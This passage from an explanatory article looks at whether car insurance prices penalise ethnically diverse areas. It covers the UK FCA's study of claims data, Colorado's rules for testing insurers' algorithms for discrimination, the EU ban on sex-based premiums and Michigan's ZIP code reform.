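In Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*, James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if all else is equal. This is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because it is also true of every driver in the table of invented postcodes. Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* points out that, under the Equality Act, a rule that never mentions ethnicity can still be indirect discrimination. A firm can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, and insurers would say that pricing by risk is one.

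A larger test by BBC Verify, the broadcaster's investigative unit, used 6,000 addresses and also produced quotes a third higher in the most ethnically diverse parts of England, according to Motor Finance Online. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that the average quote for a 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta was £1,975 in one part of Sandwell, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in a more diverse part nearby. The two areas had similar official scores for crime and road accidents, but those scores are crude next to an insurer's own claims records, so it is unclear whether the £821 difference reflected risk.

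### When the regulator has the claims data

Britain's FCA could go further because it can order insurers to hand over data. In December 2025 its staff published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues), which used 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. The researchers matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of its neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, and compared premiums after allowing for the insurer's expected claims costs, the customer's age, whether the area was rural or urban, and details of the policy.

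In Luton, where 43% of residents are from ethnic minorities, this reduced a gap of almost £300 to £28, on an average premium of £627. The unexplained gap was £24 in West London and £4 in Ipswich. Barakov and colleagues can't say what explains the remainder, because they didn't have the insurers' full algorithms. They suggest it could reflect overheads, or extra caution where insurers have little data. The FCA concluded that risk "overwhelmingly" explained the differences, and that the way to narrow them was to reduce the cost of claims.

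This is much better evidence than the test quotes, and it weakens the argument that insurers add a large surcharge for living in a diverse area. But the adjustment relies on the insurers' own estimates of expected claims, which already include the effect of the postcode. In the invented market where commutes cause the claims, the insurer would expect a city driver to cost $560 and charge her $560. The FCA's method would show no unexplained price difference, even though the postcode was only a proxy for commuting.

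Barakov and colleagues partly checked the estimates against the claims insurers paid. Insurers overestimated claims by a roughly constant amount, except in the most diverse tenth of neighbourhoods, where the amount was slightly larger. Premiums there were also higher, so the overestimate was proportionally smaller. This suggests insurers weren't inflating the risk of diverse areas, but the check is weak because 53% of the claims-paid figures were missing or zero.

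Citizens Advice has since shifted its argument to whether people can afford cover, and more disclosure wouldn't lower anybody's premium. In a July 2026 letter to MPs, it accepted that risk largely explained the differences, but was disappointed that nobody had then looked at ways to help people with high premiums, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026).

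### Testing outcomes in Colorado

Colorado has tried to make insurers do such checks themselves. Its 2021 law covers insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores, or algorithms that rely on it. It forbids them to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics, even unintentionally. An insurer breaks the law if it uses a factor that correlates with such a characteristic and leads to worse outcomes for the group than the factor's link to losses and costs reasonably justifies. An insurer can't defend itself by showing that its variables are on a permitted list.

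In 2023, the state's insurance regulator required life insurers to document how they govern these models and test them for discrimination, and it extended the rule to car and health insurers in October 2025. A draft published in September 2023 also proposed numerical tests for life insurers. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address. If approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points or more, or premiums for the same amount of cover differed by 5% or more, the insurer would have to find out which outside variables contributed.

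The invented postcode market would fail such a test easily, since $560 is 27% more than $440 and even $536 is 16% more than $464. The test also works on a model made of a thousand decision trees, which no firm could usefully disclose to a customer. But a failed test is only a reason to investigate, because the price gap alone doesn't show whether the factor tracks risk.

The results also depend on how accurately the insurer guesses each customer's ethnicity. Suppose a method based on names is right for nine in ten drivers in each group, with errors unrelated to price. The measured gap in the first market would then be $96 instead of $120. An insurer that used only addresses and assumed that everyone in the city belonged to the minority would measure a gap of $200. Citizens Advice says British firms could instead ask customers for their ethnicity. Customers may be reluctant to tell an insurer,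 even one that promises not to use the answer in pricing.

A test that compares outcomes across groups wouldn't find an unpaid bill listed on the wrong person's credit report, because one error hardly changes a group's average. Only the customer is likely to spot the error, and only if the insurer tells her which record it used.

### Banning a factor

Lawmakers can also remove a factor, as the EU did with sex. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let countries exempt insurers if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Those countries had to ensure the data were published and kept up to date. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged its country's use of the exemption. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. It struck down the exemption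 from 21 December 2012, after which publishing the data was no longer enough to justify basing premiums on sex.

Men and women still pay different amounts on average. In Britain, men paid £27 a year more than women for car insurance when the ruling took effect and £101 more four years later, the Guardian reported in January 2017, using figures from the comparison site Confused.com. Men tend to drive further, drive more powerful cars and have worse records, and insurers are allowed to use all of these factors. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British quotes from before and after the ruling. He found that young drivers' prices rose for jobs that mostly men do, relative to jobs that mostly women do, so job titles had apparently partly replaced sex as a pricing factor.

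The wider gap doesn't mean that insurers ignored the ban, because the ruling requires the same price for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. In the Italian audit, the median difference between such pairs was zero, and the cheapest quotes were within €5 for 89% of them. Across the five cheapest quotes, however, the average for a woman was sometimes €61 lower than for the matching man and sometimes €128 higher. Identical queries nearly always gave the same price, so sex may still affect some Italian quotes, without consistently favouring men or women. A list of factors would not have revealed this, because sex should not appear on it.

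A ban can also be too narrow to change much. Michigan's 2019 reform stopped car insurers from using ZIP codes but let them price by other territories. *Premium Penalty*, an investigation by The Markup and Outlier Media, found that insurers could still charge higher rates in Black neighbourhoods. In Britain, the consumer group Which? asked MPs in July 2026 for a law to keep all non-risk factors out of insurance pricing models, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Such a law would prohibit demand-based adjustments like the $71.28 added to the driver's premium, but not necessarily the use of postcodes or credit scores, because insurers can show that both predict claims.
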